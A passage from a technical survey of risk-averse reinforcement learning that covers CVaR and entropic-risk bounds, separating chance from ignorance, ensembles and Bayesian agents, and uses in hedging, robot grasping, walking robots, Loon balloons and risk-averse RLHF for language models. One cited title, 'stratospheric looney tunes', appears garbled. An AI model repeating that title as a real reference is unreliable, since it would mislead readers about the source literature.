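for some concave utility function $u$. Setting $u(x) = -(-x)^+/\alpha$ gives CVaR, and exponential utility gives entropic risk. Chen cites work by Wang and colleagues that reduces the static version to ordinary reinforcement learning with a target. Bahrami and colleagues cite upper and lower bounds for the recursive version, and tight bounds by Essakine and Vernade (2026) for entropic risk over a fixed number of steps. Since the class includes entropic risk, no guarantee for all its members can avoid the exponential factor.

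| Objective | Source of data | Effect of caution | Matching lower bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | complete runs, known rewards | regret grows as $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ | yes, for large $K$ |
| Nested CVaR | complete runs | at least $\alpha^{-(H-1)}$ runs in the worst case | this is itself a lower bound |
| Entropic risk, $H$ steps | complete runs | exponential in $\beta H$ | yes |
| Recursive entropic risk | simulator | $e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}/\beta^2$ | yes, up to powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
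| Recursive entropic risk | fixed dataset | exponential in $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ | exponential factor only |
| Static certainty equivalents | complete runs | depends on $u$; $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ for CVaR if returns have a density | yes, for CVaR |
| Recursive certainty equivalents | simulator | depends on $u$; exponential for entropic risk | lower bounds exist |

### What the bounds mean for small α

For static CVaR, a regret of $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$ means the average gap per run falls below $\varepsilon$ after about $SA/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ runs. Reaching the same accuracy therefore takes 50 times as many runs for the worst 0.1% of outcomes as for the worst 5%.

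Chen's guarantee has further terms that grow as $1/\alpha$, and they become negligible only when the number of runs $K$ exceeds about $S^2A^2H^4/\alpha^2$. For a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that threshold is 6.4 billion runs at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 16 trillion at $\alpha = 0.001$. The algorithm may do well with far fewer runs, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Particular problems can also need much less data than the worst case. The 5% CVaRs of the shortcut and the safe route differ by 18.2, or 1.8% of the range of returns. At the worst-case rate, detecting a difference this small would take about 62,000 trips. But that rate is for failures about as common as $\alpha$. The shortcut fails much less often, so its average shortfall varies less. After about 1,200 trips, the standard error of its estimated CVaR has fallen to the size of the difference.

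That is close to the 1,000 trips it takes on average to encounter one disaster. Wang and colleagues describe low regret as a guarantee of safe exploration, which seems too strong. Their agent knows in advance how bad a disaster would be, but it has to learn how likely one is by taking the risk. If it learns by acting in the world, it may not find out that the shortcut is dangerous until a disaster happens.

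## Chance and ignorance as two sources of risk

An agent that knows the shortcut fails once in a thousand trips can calculate the risk of the next trip exactly, but an agent that knows only that it has made 400 trips without a failure has to estimate it. The failure rate may well be 0.1%, since 400 safe trips in a row would then have a probability of 67%. But the 95% upper bound on the rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/400}$, or about 0.75%, more than seven times as high.

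The first agent faces only aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains however much data it collects. The second also faces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. About 3,000 safe trips would lower the second agent's upper bound on the failure probability to 0.001, but neither agent could learn from any number of trips whether the next one will fail.

### Splitting the variance

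The usual way to separate chance from ignorance is the law of total variance. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, here the failure rate, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid \theta]\big).$$

The first term is the variance that would remain, on average, if the agent knew $\theta$. The second measures how much the mean return differs between the values of $\theta$ that the agent considers possible.

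Suppose the second agent began by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After 400 safe trips, its average estimate of the rate is 1/402. The return of the next trip then has a variance of about 2,531, of which chance contributes 2,525 and ignorance 6. For the total return over a thousand trips, chance contributes 2.5 million to the variance and ignorance 6.3 million. Ignorance contributes more over many trips because an error in the estimated failure rate affects every trip, while independent accidents partly average out.

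Splitting variance into chance and ignorance is a poor guide to tail risk. On a single trip, ignorance accounts for only 0.25% of the variance, yet the 5% CVaR is −40.2 under this belief about the rate, compared with −10.2 for a known rate of 0.001. No general formula divides CVaR itself into a part for chance and a part for ignorance.

The terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" don't have fixed meanings. Greenberg and colleagues call variation in the environment's conditions epistemic and variation in the agent's actions aleatoric. In their Guarded Maze, more runs would teach the agent how often a guard appears but not whether one is there in a given run, so most researchers would call the guard's presence aleatoric. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction is clear only within a chosen model. A coin toss is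 normally a matter of chance, but it becomes a matter of ignorance for someone who could measure the coin's motion.

*Position* (2025) shows that definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. Suppose an agent has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one in which an action always works and one in which it always fails. Its epistemic uncertainty is very high if defined as disagreement between the models, but close to zero if defined by how many models remain.

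### Why a learned return distribution misses ignorance

*Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control* (2022) notes that the spread of a learned return distribution can reflect both chance and ignorance early in training, but mainly reflects chance later. After 400 safe trips, a well-trained critic therefore predicts a return of 10 for the shortcut with no spread, and even a very risk-averse agent takes the shortcut.

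In a state that the agent has never visited, the predicted return distribution depends on how the network extrapolates. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that ignorance can affect the spread there, so the spread isn't a clean measure of chance. It isn't a reliable measure of ignorance either, because the network may extrapolate to a narrow distribution of high returns. An agent averse to the tail of that distribution then won't avoid the state, however small its $\alpha$.

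### Ensembles

A common remedy is to train several networks from different random starting points, or on different samples of the data, and treat their disagreement as a sign of ignorance. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) gave a driving agent ten estimates of each action's value. During training, the agent subtracted a multiple of the variance among these estimates from each value. An adversary, which preferred actions with high variance, took control of the car for one step in every eleven.

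In a racing simulator that deducted 2.5 points for each crash, an agent trained with both an adversary and variance terms lost an average of 0.1 points per run to crashes while an adversary interfered. An agent trained with an adversary but without the variance terms lost 1.0, and an ordinary DQN agent lost 4.0. Pan and colleagues call the variance among the agent's value estimates "risk", but each estimate is of a mean return, so fully trained estimates would all value the shortcut at 8.99 and show no disagreement. The agent also ignored the variance during testing, so the benefit came from what it had practised in training.

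An ensemble of distributional critics can estimate uncertainty from both chance and ignorance. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) measures ignorance by how much each quantile varies between critics, and chance by the variance of the quantiles after averaging them across critics. If one critic predicts a certain return of 0 and another predicts −1 or 1 with equal probability, their means agree, but this method attributes half of the total variance to ignorance.

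Ensembles can also predict the outcome of an action. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, trained an ensemble of networks on varied simulations in which accidents did no lasting harm. They then moved the agent to an unfamiliar environment and compared two kinds of caution. Reward-based caution scores a plan by the worst half of its predicted returns. State-based caution subtracts a penalty that depends on how many networks predict a catastrophe, so the designer must label catastrophic states during training.

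State-based caution worked better. With a car twice as wide as any in training, it was the only method that completed a turn. On a running robot with a disabled foot, it earned about 1,400 points, compared with nearly 1,200 for an agent without caution and 750 for reward-based caution. Neither kind of caution could cope with a very large change. When the agent had to balance a pole at least about twice as long as any in training, almost every method failed in every run, and caution only delayed the failure.

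*Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (Radic Webster and Flach, 2021) penalised plans whose predicted states varied widely. The agent stayed in familiar areas but earned less reward. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses an ensemble to build an uncertainty set of action values, and the agent chooses a policy that is robust to the values in that set.

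### How well ensembles detect ignorance

All of these methods assume that disagreement between the networks increases with ignorance. *UNIQ* (2026) summarises evidence that the networks mostly agree on familiar data and disagree on unfamiliar data. But the scale of disagreement depends on the task, so a penalty that works in one task may be too weak in another. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports good coverage in some examples, though rarely as good as that of Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method for modelling unknown functions. It found no appreciable gain from using more than ten networks.

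Other tests, mostly outside reinforcement learning, found that networks can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found close agreement even on shifted data where errors grew. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found that measured ignorance didn't fall steadily as data increased, and that it collapsed as networks grew. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) suggests that the collapse occurs because a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones, which makes large networks resemble one another. Splitting large networks into smaller models recovered some of the disagreement.

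*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives theoretical reasons to doubt that disagreement among an ensemble's networks is a reliable measure of the agent's ignorance. If training has a unique best solution, every network converges to it and the disagreement disappears, even if the agent is still ignorant. If many solutions fit the data, the disagreement comes from the networks' random starting points, and its size depends on a training setting. Practical ensembles fall between these two cases. Better methods may exist. In a synthetic test, *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) got better-calibrated estimates from networks with a suitable built-in prior than from an ensemble.

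Disagreement among the networks can't reveal a rare disaster that is missing from the data, even when the state is familiar and the data about it are plentiful. If all 400 trips returned 10, every resample of those trips also contains only 10s, so all the networks learn to predict 10, although the failure rate could be 0.75%. Disagreement may still reveal that a state is unfamiliar.

### Bayesian models

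A Bayesian agent can allow for a failure that it hasn't seen, because its prior belief gives failures some probability from the start. The designer must then decide where to apply the risk measure:

- *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calculates the mean return under each possible model and applies CVaR to the agent's belief about those means.
- Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply a single CVaR to the total return, which varies because of both chance and ignorance.
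- Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, apply one risk measure to chance within each model and another to the results across models. They prove that simply adding the two risks is a special case, in which the second measure is a plain average.

The table gives the value of one trip by the shortcut under each approach, using the 5% CVaR as the risk measure. For the unknown rate, the agent starts with a uniform prior and has observed 400 safe trips.

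| Objective | Known rate of 0.001 | Unknown rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 8.99 | 7.49 |
| CVaR over models of the mean | 8.99 | −0.01 |
| CVaR of the total return | −10.2 | −40.2 |
| CVaR over models of the CVaR | −10.2 | −190 |

With an unknown rate, even an agent that maximises the mean prefers the safe route, worth 8.

Rigter and colleagues add everything the agent has observed to its state, so it can plan for what it will learn. They also extend the adversary behind static CVaR so that its budget of $1/\alpha$ covers bad models as well as bad transitions. At the 5% level the budget is 20, so the adversary could make a bad model four times as likely and an accident within that model five times as likely.

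Their betting game shows why an average model isn't enough. The agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet in six rounds. Its prior gives an average chance of winning of 10/11, but the true chance is very uncertain. Six losses in a row have a probability of about one in 1.8 million under the average model but 1.9% under the full prior, because each loss suggests that the odds are bad. At $\alpha = 0.03$, the agent that used the full prior had a CVaR of 9.98, compared with 0 for the one that used the average model.

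In a navigation task with unknown traffic, the Bayesian agent at $\alpha = 0.2$ had a CVaR of 27.8, against 21.5 for an agent that maximised the mean. The Bayesian agent's mean return was lower, at 38.3 against 50.2. The tests drew each environment from the agent's own prior, so the prior was always correct. The algorithm also extends the risk-level method that Hau and colleagues later refuted. It may therefore not find the best policy even with unlimited computation, although the measured returns don't depend on the method's derivation being correct.

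### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

A designer may be unable to describe every possible disaster. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, studied an idealised agent for this problem. The agent has a countable collection of world-models and updates its belief in each. At every step, it selects the most probable models until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of its belief, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case mean return across those models. It asks a mentor, such as a person, to act if the mentor might do much better or if every policy's worst-case mean return is 0, the lowest possible.

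Let $E$ be an event that has never happened. The probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world-model $\mu$. The proof uses a copy of $\mu$ in which every reward is 0 once $E$ has happened, and $c_E$ is that copy's prior weight relative to $\mu$. Until $E$ happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no data can favour one over the other. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy therefore stays among the models that the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

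The designer never has to define $E$, but the guarantee may require extreme pessimism. If $w(\mu) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.001$, keeping the probability below 5% requires $\beta$ above 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which should raise the weight of the true model.

They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they give no bound on how long this takes. The results require the true world to be among the agent's models, and the calculations are intractable in general. The theorem also doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones, so the agent may avoid harmless novelties, and it doesn't stop the mentor from causing a disaster.

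### Exploring while averse to risk

An agent that avoids whatever it doesn't know can't discover that an unfamiliar action is safe. Ordinary reinforcement learning often solves this problem with optimism, making the agent overvalue actions it has rarely tried so that it tries them. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) adapted this idea to CVaR. If the agent has tried an action $n$ times, their method moves a probability of $c/\sqrt{n}$ from the action's worst outcomes to the best possible return, where $c$ sets the degree of optimism. They proved that, for a fixed policy and a large enough $c$, the CVaR estimate is very likely to be at least as high as the true value.

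The method learned good policies faster than random exploration in simulations of machine replacement and HIV treatment. In a diabetes simulator, the agent was also safer overall because it found a good policy sooner. It reduced the share of runs with dangerous blood-sugar levels during learning from 11.2% to 4.2%, from 2.3% to 1.4% and from 3.3% to 1.7% for three simulated patients.

This advantage disappears when disasters are very rare. With $c = 1$ and a highest possible return of 10, the shortcut's disasters would have no effect on the method's estimates for the first million trips. The shortcut's estimated 5% CVaR would fall below 8 only after about 1.2 million trips and about 1,200 disasters. Keramati and colleagues recommend the method for outcomes that are "undesirable but not catastrophic".

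McCarthy and colleagues combined optimism with a limit on the CVaR of a separate cost. During exploration, their agent uses higher reward estimates and lower cost estimates where its critics disagree. They tested it in a version of the Guarded Maze where the short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long path always has a cost of 4. The agent had to keep its average cost in the worst 5% of runs below 5. With a guard probability of 0.15, it learned the long path in all ten training runs, while a similar agent without optimism did so in six. With a probability of 0.1, the counts were eight and three. The researchers had to add a small bonus on the long path to encourage exploration.

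In a simulation of a building's energy use, optimism improved the average reward from −1,418 to −1,299 and barely changed the CVaR of the cost. McCarthy and colleagues aim for a policy that is safe once training ends and don't guarantee safety during exploration. If even one failure is unacceptable, the agent has to learn about failures from a simulator, existing data or a mentor.

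## Use in finance, robotics and driving

Researchers have tested these methods on practical problems ranging from simulated markets to balloons in the stratosphere. The balloon controller, which went into routine operation, learned the whole distribution of returns but chose actions using only the average. Agents that chose actions using a tail measure have run on real robots, but only in trials of roughly 15 to 210 attempts per policy.

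### Expected shortfall in bank regulation

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for bank capital. Its 2016 standard for market risk replaced VaR with CVaR, which it calls expected shortfall, as the main measure in banks' own models. Banks had used the VaR of the worst 1% of outcomes, and the new standard uses the CVaR of the worst 2.5%. The two measures are nearly equal for Gaussian returns, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations below the mean, but they differ widely for the shortcut, where the 1% VaR is 10 and the 2.5% CVaR is −30.4.

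The standard still uses VaR in two places. Supervisors check a bank's model by counting the days on which losses exceed its VaR, and the capital charge for defaults uses VaR at the 99.9% level. The standard only sets how much capital a bank must hold and doesn't require a trading program to maximise CVaR.

### Deep hedging

Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, trained neural networks to choose the trades with which a firm hedges an option it has sold. If the firm charges a price $p$ for the option, owes an uncertain payment $H$ at the end, holds $\delta_k$ units of the hedging assets at date $k$ and pays total trading costs $C$, its final result is

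$$W = p - H + \sum_k \delta_k \cdot (S_{k+1} - S_k) - C,$$

where $S_k$ is the vector of asset prices. A separate network for each date takes in market information and the previous holdings and outputs the new holdings. To train the networks for CVaR, the algorithm simulates price paths, calculates $W$ on each, and adjusts the network parameters together with the target in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. It applies the formula once, to the final result, so the agent acts on static CVaR. It needs no critic and no Bellman equation, because the algorithm can differentiate $W$ directly with respect to every trade.

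The main test used a call option on a stock that started at 100, with 30 daily trades and no transaction costs. Prices followed the Heston model, in which volatility itself varies randomly. At a risk level of 0.5, the trained policy performed much like the standard mathematical hedge for this model. The firm had to charge 1.94 for its CVaR to be zero, compared with a standard model price of 1.69. At the stricter level of 0.01, it had to charge 3.49. If it charged 1.69, its CVaR would be −0.25 at the 0.5 level and −1.80 at the 0.01 level. The policy trained at the stricter level had smaller extreme losses but a larger average hedging error.

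Buehler and colleagues also trained networks to minimize entropic risk with trading costs. Theory for simpler markets predicts that the extra amount a seller must charge grows as the two-thirds power of the cost rate, so costs eight times as high should quadruple it. The networks reproduced this relationship in a simple market and in the Heston model with two hedging assets, for which there were no earlier results.

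All of these tests used simulated prices, and the test paths came from the same model as the training paths. They show that the optimiser works, but not how the policy would perform in a crash whose probability the model underestimates. The strict CVaR objective also left very little data for each update, since on average fewer than three of the 256 paths fall in the worst 1%. The networks in the Heston test received the current price, the variance and the previous holdings, but not the profit so far, which the best policy for static CVaR can depend on.

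### Later hedging agents and what banks disclose

Deep hedging may add little when there are no trading costs. *Hedging Goals* (2021) found that it could not consistently beat the benchmark in that case. With trading costs, it had a better 5% VaR than ordinary daily hedging and covered the firm's obligation more often.

Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, combined an implicit quantile network with a CVaR objective. A controller adjusts which quantile levels the network samples, so that enough of them fall in the tail. A separate safety layer then changes each proposed trade as little as possible to satisfy limits on positions and trading speed. In synthetic markets, the system improved the lower tail and never broke a hard limit when the safety layer could satisfy all its constraints exactly. The lack of violations is close to true by definition, and it supports the safety layer more than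 the learned aversion to risk. Zhang did not test the system by replaying real market data.

The extreme-value hedging experiments described earlier also used simulated prices. Lim and Malik's option test used real stock prices, but it was too small to provide much information about crashes.

Two of the four researchers who developed deep hedging worked at J.P. Morgan. *Deep Bellman Hedging* (2022) cites a US patent filing by Buehler, Moussu and Wood for a method of optimising hedging strategies. The filing shows commercial interest, but not that a bank trades this way or which risk measure it uses. Banks have good reason to keep a profitable hedging method secret, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that they don't use one. Without such reports, outsiders can't check how such a policy behaved when markets fell.

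### Driving

Much of the work on driving, including the car-following game of Greenberg and colleagues, is done in simulation. In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) trained simulated cars to maximise CVaR at a risk level that the user can change while the car is driving. Their method models returns as Gaussian, as Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. This is a serious limitation for rare crashes, because the agent, like one with a variance penalty, could not distinguish a return distribution with a rare large loss from one with a rare large gain if both had the same mean and variance.

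The best-known racing agent is Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy, which plays a realistic driving game. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained it with a critic that learned quantiles of the return, but its policy maximised their average, so any caution had to come from the rewards, which included penalties for collisions and for leaving the track. Against a team of leading human players, Sophy's team lost a match in July 2021 and won the rematch in October. The matches demonstrated the agent's speed, but two are too few to estimate how often it would have rare accidents.

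Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021) tested a planner called STEP with wheeled and legged robots on real terrain, including an abandoned subway and a lava tube. STEP uses CVaR to judge how dangerous uncertain ground is. Because it plans from a map and a model of the robot, the tests are evidence for CVaR but not for risk-averse reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can't tell from a robotaxi's crash record whether its planner optimises a tail measure. The same low crash rate could come from a CVaR term, or from an ordinary average with a large penalty for collisions and fixed limits on speed and distance. Unless the company publishes the planner's objective, outsiders can't attribute its safety record to a tail measure, even if the planner uses one.

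### Grasping with real arms

Bodnar, Li and colleagues carried out one of the larger physical tests in *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019). A robot arm uses camera images to try to pick up any object from a bin. The reward is 1 for a successful grasp, with a penalty of 0.01 per step. The agents learned from 559,642 recorded episodes, and each policy then made 210 attempts across seven robots.

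Besides CVaR, the researchers used the Wang measure, a distortion measure from insurance that changes a cumulative probability $u$ to

$$g(u) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u) + \eta\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and a positive $\eta$ means risk aversion. Unlike CVaR, it gives every quantile some weight. At $\eta = 0.75$, the strength in this test, it would raise the shortcut's probability of disaster from 0.001 to about 0.01.

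| What the agent maximised | Successful grasps |
|---|---|
| Mean return, no learned distribution | 70.0% |
| Mean of a learned distribution | 82.0% |
| CVaR at level 0.4 | 85.2% |
| Wang measure, risk-averse | 87.6% |
| Wang measure, risk-seeking | 78.1% |
| Prospect-theory probability weighting | 75.7% |

The benefit of learning the distribution is fairly clear, at 12 percentage points with a standard error of about 4. The further gain from risk aversion is less certain. The best of the three risk-averse policies the researchers tried beat the policy that maximized the mean of the learned distribution by 5.6 points, with a standard error of about 3.5. All three applied their risk measure afresh at every step, a greedy rule that Lim and Malik showed can be wrong for both static and nested risk.

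The robots' gripper fingers sometimes broke when they hit an object or the bin too hard. The three risk-averse policies broke one finger in a total of 630 attempts, while three risk-neutral policies broke eight in 630. The single risk-seeking policy broke four in 210. Bodnar and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are too small for statistical significance, and four of the eight risk-neutral breakages came from the agent that did not learn a distribution. The reward did not penalize broken fingers, so if the risk-averse policies were gentler, it was because rough contact made a grasp less likely to succeed.

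Caution also had drawbacks. The CVaR policy deliberately dropped badly held objects to get a better grip, but with paper cup sleeves, which are hard to grasp, the risk-averse agents often kept searching for a perfect position and never attempted a grasp. In simulation, a policy with CVaR at level 0.25 was unstable during training because it tended towards stopping immediately, which incurs no penalty.

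In one set of simulations, the distributional agents also did little or no better than the ordinary one when trained on fixed datasets. None of the agents learned to grasp reasonably well from a dataset of mostly successful grasps.

### Walking robots

Schneider and colleagues trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with a critic that learns quantiles of the return. The policy is trained to increase the Wang measure of that distribution and takes the risk parameter $\eta$ as an input, so an operator can adjust how much risk the robot takes as it walks. On a simulated obstacle course, the robot descended steep stairs safely every time in the risk-averse setting but did not attempt to climb a 55 cm barrier. In the risk-seeking setting, it usually got over the barrier but usually fell on the stairs.

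The researchers commanded a real ANYmal robot to walk up steps of two heights. The table converts their percentages to numbers of tries. The percentages imply eight tries per setting on the lower step and seven on the higher one, although the paper's text reverses these numbers.

| Setting | 27 cm step | 41 cm step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2 refused, 4 failed, 2 climbed | 6 refused, 1 failed |
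| Risk-neutral | 1 refused, 6 failed, 1 climbed | 7 failed |
| Risk-seeking | 3 failed, 5 climbed | 7 failed |

The risk-averse robot failed least often overall, mainly because it did not attempt to climb. This was clearly right on the higher step, which the robot could not climb at any risk setting. On the lower step, however, the risk-seeking robot succeeded more often and failed less often. Not attempting a climb can therefore be correct or too cautious, and the robot cannot always distinguish the two.

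CVaR did worst of the variants in the simulated comparison. Schneider and colleagues suggest that training became less stable because CVaR ignores the better part of the distribution. Greenberg and colleagues described a similar problem, blindness to success. Learning the distribution didn't improve average performance. With a risk-neutral objective, the new method had a return of 27.6, compared with 27.9 for PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm.

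Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, kept the mean return as the objective and added a lower limit on CVaR. They set the limit near the current VaR, which is never below CVaR, so the constraint keeps pushing the agent to improve its worst runs. They trained the policies on flat simulated ground, then tested them on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on a ramp and on artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath. On the grass, the robot had to stay on its feet and follow commands for 80 seconds.

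| Policy | Success on ramp | Success on grass |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR limit at level 0.05 | 55% | 85% |
| CVaR limit at level 0.25 | 70% | 60% |
| Ordinary PPO | 30% | 55% |

All three policies succeeded every time on flat ground. The paper reports 15 trials per policy in each setting, but several of these percentages are impossible with 15 trials. If 15 is right, even the gap between 85% and 55% on grass is less than two standard errors. The most cautious policy again failed partly because it was too cautious, and it could not climb the ramp in 30% of its tries.

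The method also accounts for only part of the tail. To save time, it cuts each training run short and adds the estimated mean value of what would have followed. A fall before the cut counts as a bad outcome, but a rare fall after it only slightly lowers that mean.

No single risk level was best everywhere. In eight altered simulations, more caution helped with sensor drift, delayed commands, rough ground and pushes, while ordinary PPO did best on a steady slope. Zeng and Dixit therefore let a bandit algorithm choose among the three policies during operation by trying each and increasingly favouring the one with the highest reward. Within about two minutes, it settled on PPO on flat ground and on the 0.25 policy on the ramp. On grass, however, it ruled out the 0.05 policy, which stayed on its feet most often, because that policy earned less reward per second, a problem the researchers acknowledge.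 Choosing the level of caution by average reward can undo the caution an agent learned in training.

### Balloons in routine operation

Loon, an Alphabet company, provided internet service from balloons in the stratosphere. A balloon can only rise or sink, so it steers by finding a height where the wind blows the right way. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, by Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, describes a learned controller that kept balloons near a fixed location.

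Loon's balloon controller used QR-DQN and ran the fleet over Kenya, according to *how to drive a balloon*. But it did not act on the tail of the distribution it learned. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL* (2020), a research summary, gives the objective as the expected discounted reward, with a reward of 1 whenever the balloon is within 50 km of its target.

*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes how Loon put a learned balloon controller into service. The controller, a neural network, trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. In July 2019, a balloon using it flew over Peru near a balloon using Loon's older, hand-designed controller, and stayed closer to the target. In a 39-day trial over the Pacific that followed, the learned controller flew balloons for nearly 3,000 hours, kept them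 in range more often than the older system and used less power. Loon then adopted it for normal operations, which continued until the company closed in 2021.

The learned controller looked more cautious than its predecessor, which tended to rush towards the target and overshoot. The new controller's caution came from maximising an average, so cautious behaviour does not prove that an objective is risk-averse. Loon also relied on a separate safety layer around the network to keep the balloons safe.

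Candido reports time in range and power use but no accident rate. Even if the 3,000-hour Pacific trial had no accidents, the 95% upper limit on the accident rate would still be about one per 1,000 hours, or one every six weeks, for a balloon that might stay aloft for most of a year.

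## Tail-risk objectives for language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, where a rare bad outcome may be an abusive reply or dangerous advice. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds one token, a word or part of a word. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, describe three steps. The developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on good examples. People then compare pairs of its replies, and the developer fits a reward model $r(x,y)$ that gives higher scores to the replies $y$ that people prefer for a prompt $x$. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

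$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta_{\mathrm{KL}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from the first step. The KL penalty, with weight $\beta_{\mathrm{KL}}$, discourages the policy from drifting far from that model. Because the first term is an average, many good replies can outweigh a few harmful ones.

### Which tail?

A reply can get a low score because the prompt was hard, because the model sampled a bad reply by chance, because the annotator dislikes that kind of reply, or because the reward model is wrong. A designer using CVaR has to decide which of these should count as risk. Suppose four models each score 0 half the time and 10 the other half, for different reasons, while a bland fifth model always scores 4.

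| Model | What decides between 0 and 10 | Objective that values it at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven | the prompt | CVaR over prompts |
| Erratic | the random choice of reply | CVaR over samples for each prompt |
| Divisive | the annotator | CVaR over annotators |
| Unfamiliar | which of two equally plausible reward models is right | CVaR over reward models |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, each objective assigns 0 to one of the four models and 5 to the other three, because it takes the tail over one source of variation and averages over the rest. Training on CVaR over prompts would therefore favor the bland model over the uneven one but not over the erratic one, while training on CVaR over samples would favor it over the erratic one but not over the uneven one.

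The four cases also differ in whether caution lowers the average score. The erratic model could score 10 every time by always giving its better reply, which would maximise both its mean and its CVaR. For a fixed prompt and fixed scores, the two objectives have the same best policy, because all the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. In practice they produce different policies, because the KL penalty discourages the model from always giving one reply and training stops before it reaches the best policy. But a model can't control which annotator reads its reply or whether the reward model is right. Caution about those can lower the average score, as choosing the safe route over the shortcut lowers the mean return.

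### Training on the worst part of a batch

Chaudhary and colleagues gave an early demonstration with GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). At each update, GPT-2 completes 128 prompts. The algorithm gradually restricts training to the lowest-scoring completions, on a schedule like that of Greenberg and colleagues. In a movie-review task, it uses all 128 completions for the first 30 updates, then steadily fewer, until it uses only the worst 40% for the last 5% of training. In a task with toxic comments, the final share is 20%.

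Since a batch mixes completions of different prompts, the worst ones reflect both hard prompts and unlucky samples. The algorithm uses PPO instead of the CVaR gradient derived earlier. That gradient only makes the actions of bad runs less likely, while PPO compares each completion with a critic's prediction and can reinforce the better completions among the worst. In effect, the algorithm is close to ordinary RLHF with extra training on hard prompts.

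The models had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone and other texts without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the prompts whose own text scored lowest. Higher scores are better.

| Task and model | No fine-tuning | RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, GPT-2 | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Movie reviews, GPT-J | −2.67 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
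| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The GPT-2 scores for the two training methods are averages over three runs. The gap on movie reviews is only about two standard errors, but the gaps on the toxicity tasks are clearer. The GPT-J result comes from a single run that covered 70% of the training data.

Average scores over all prompts rose too, from 1.01 to 1.24 for GPT-J on reviews and from 4.29 to 4.58 for GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts. This is surprising because ordinary RLHF optimizes the average. Extra training on hard prompts may have sped up learning. The risk-averse models may also have drifted further from the reference model. On reviews, GPT-2's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

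The experiments provide little evidence about rare harm, because the worst 40% or 20% of a batch is too large a share to isolate rare cases. The same classifiers also produced both the training rewards and the test scores. One prompt called a film awful and its plot stupid, then ended with "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which the classifier scored at 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the ordinary model's continuation. The task rewarded a positive tone even when it made the review contradict itself.

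### An adjustable risk level

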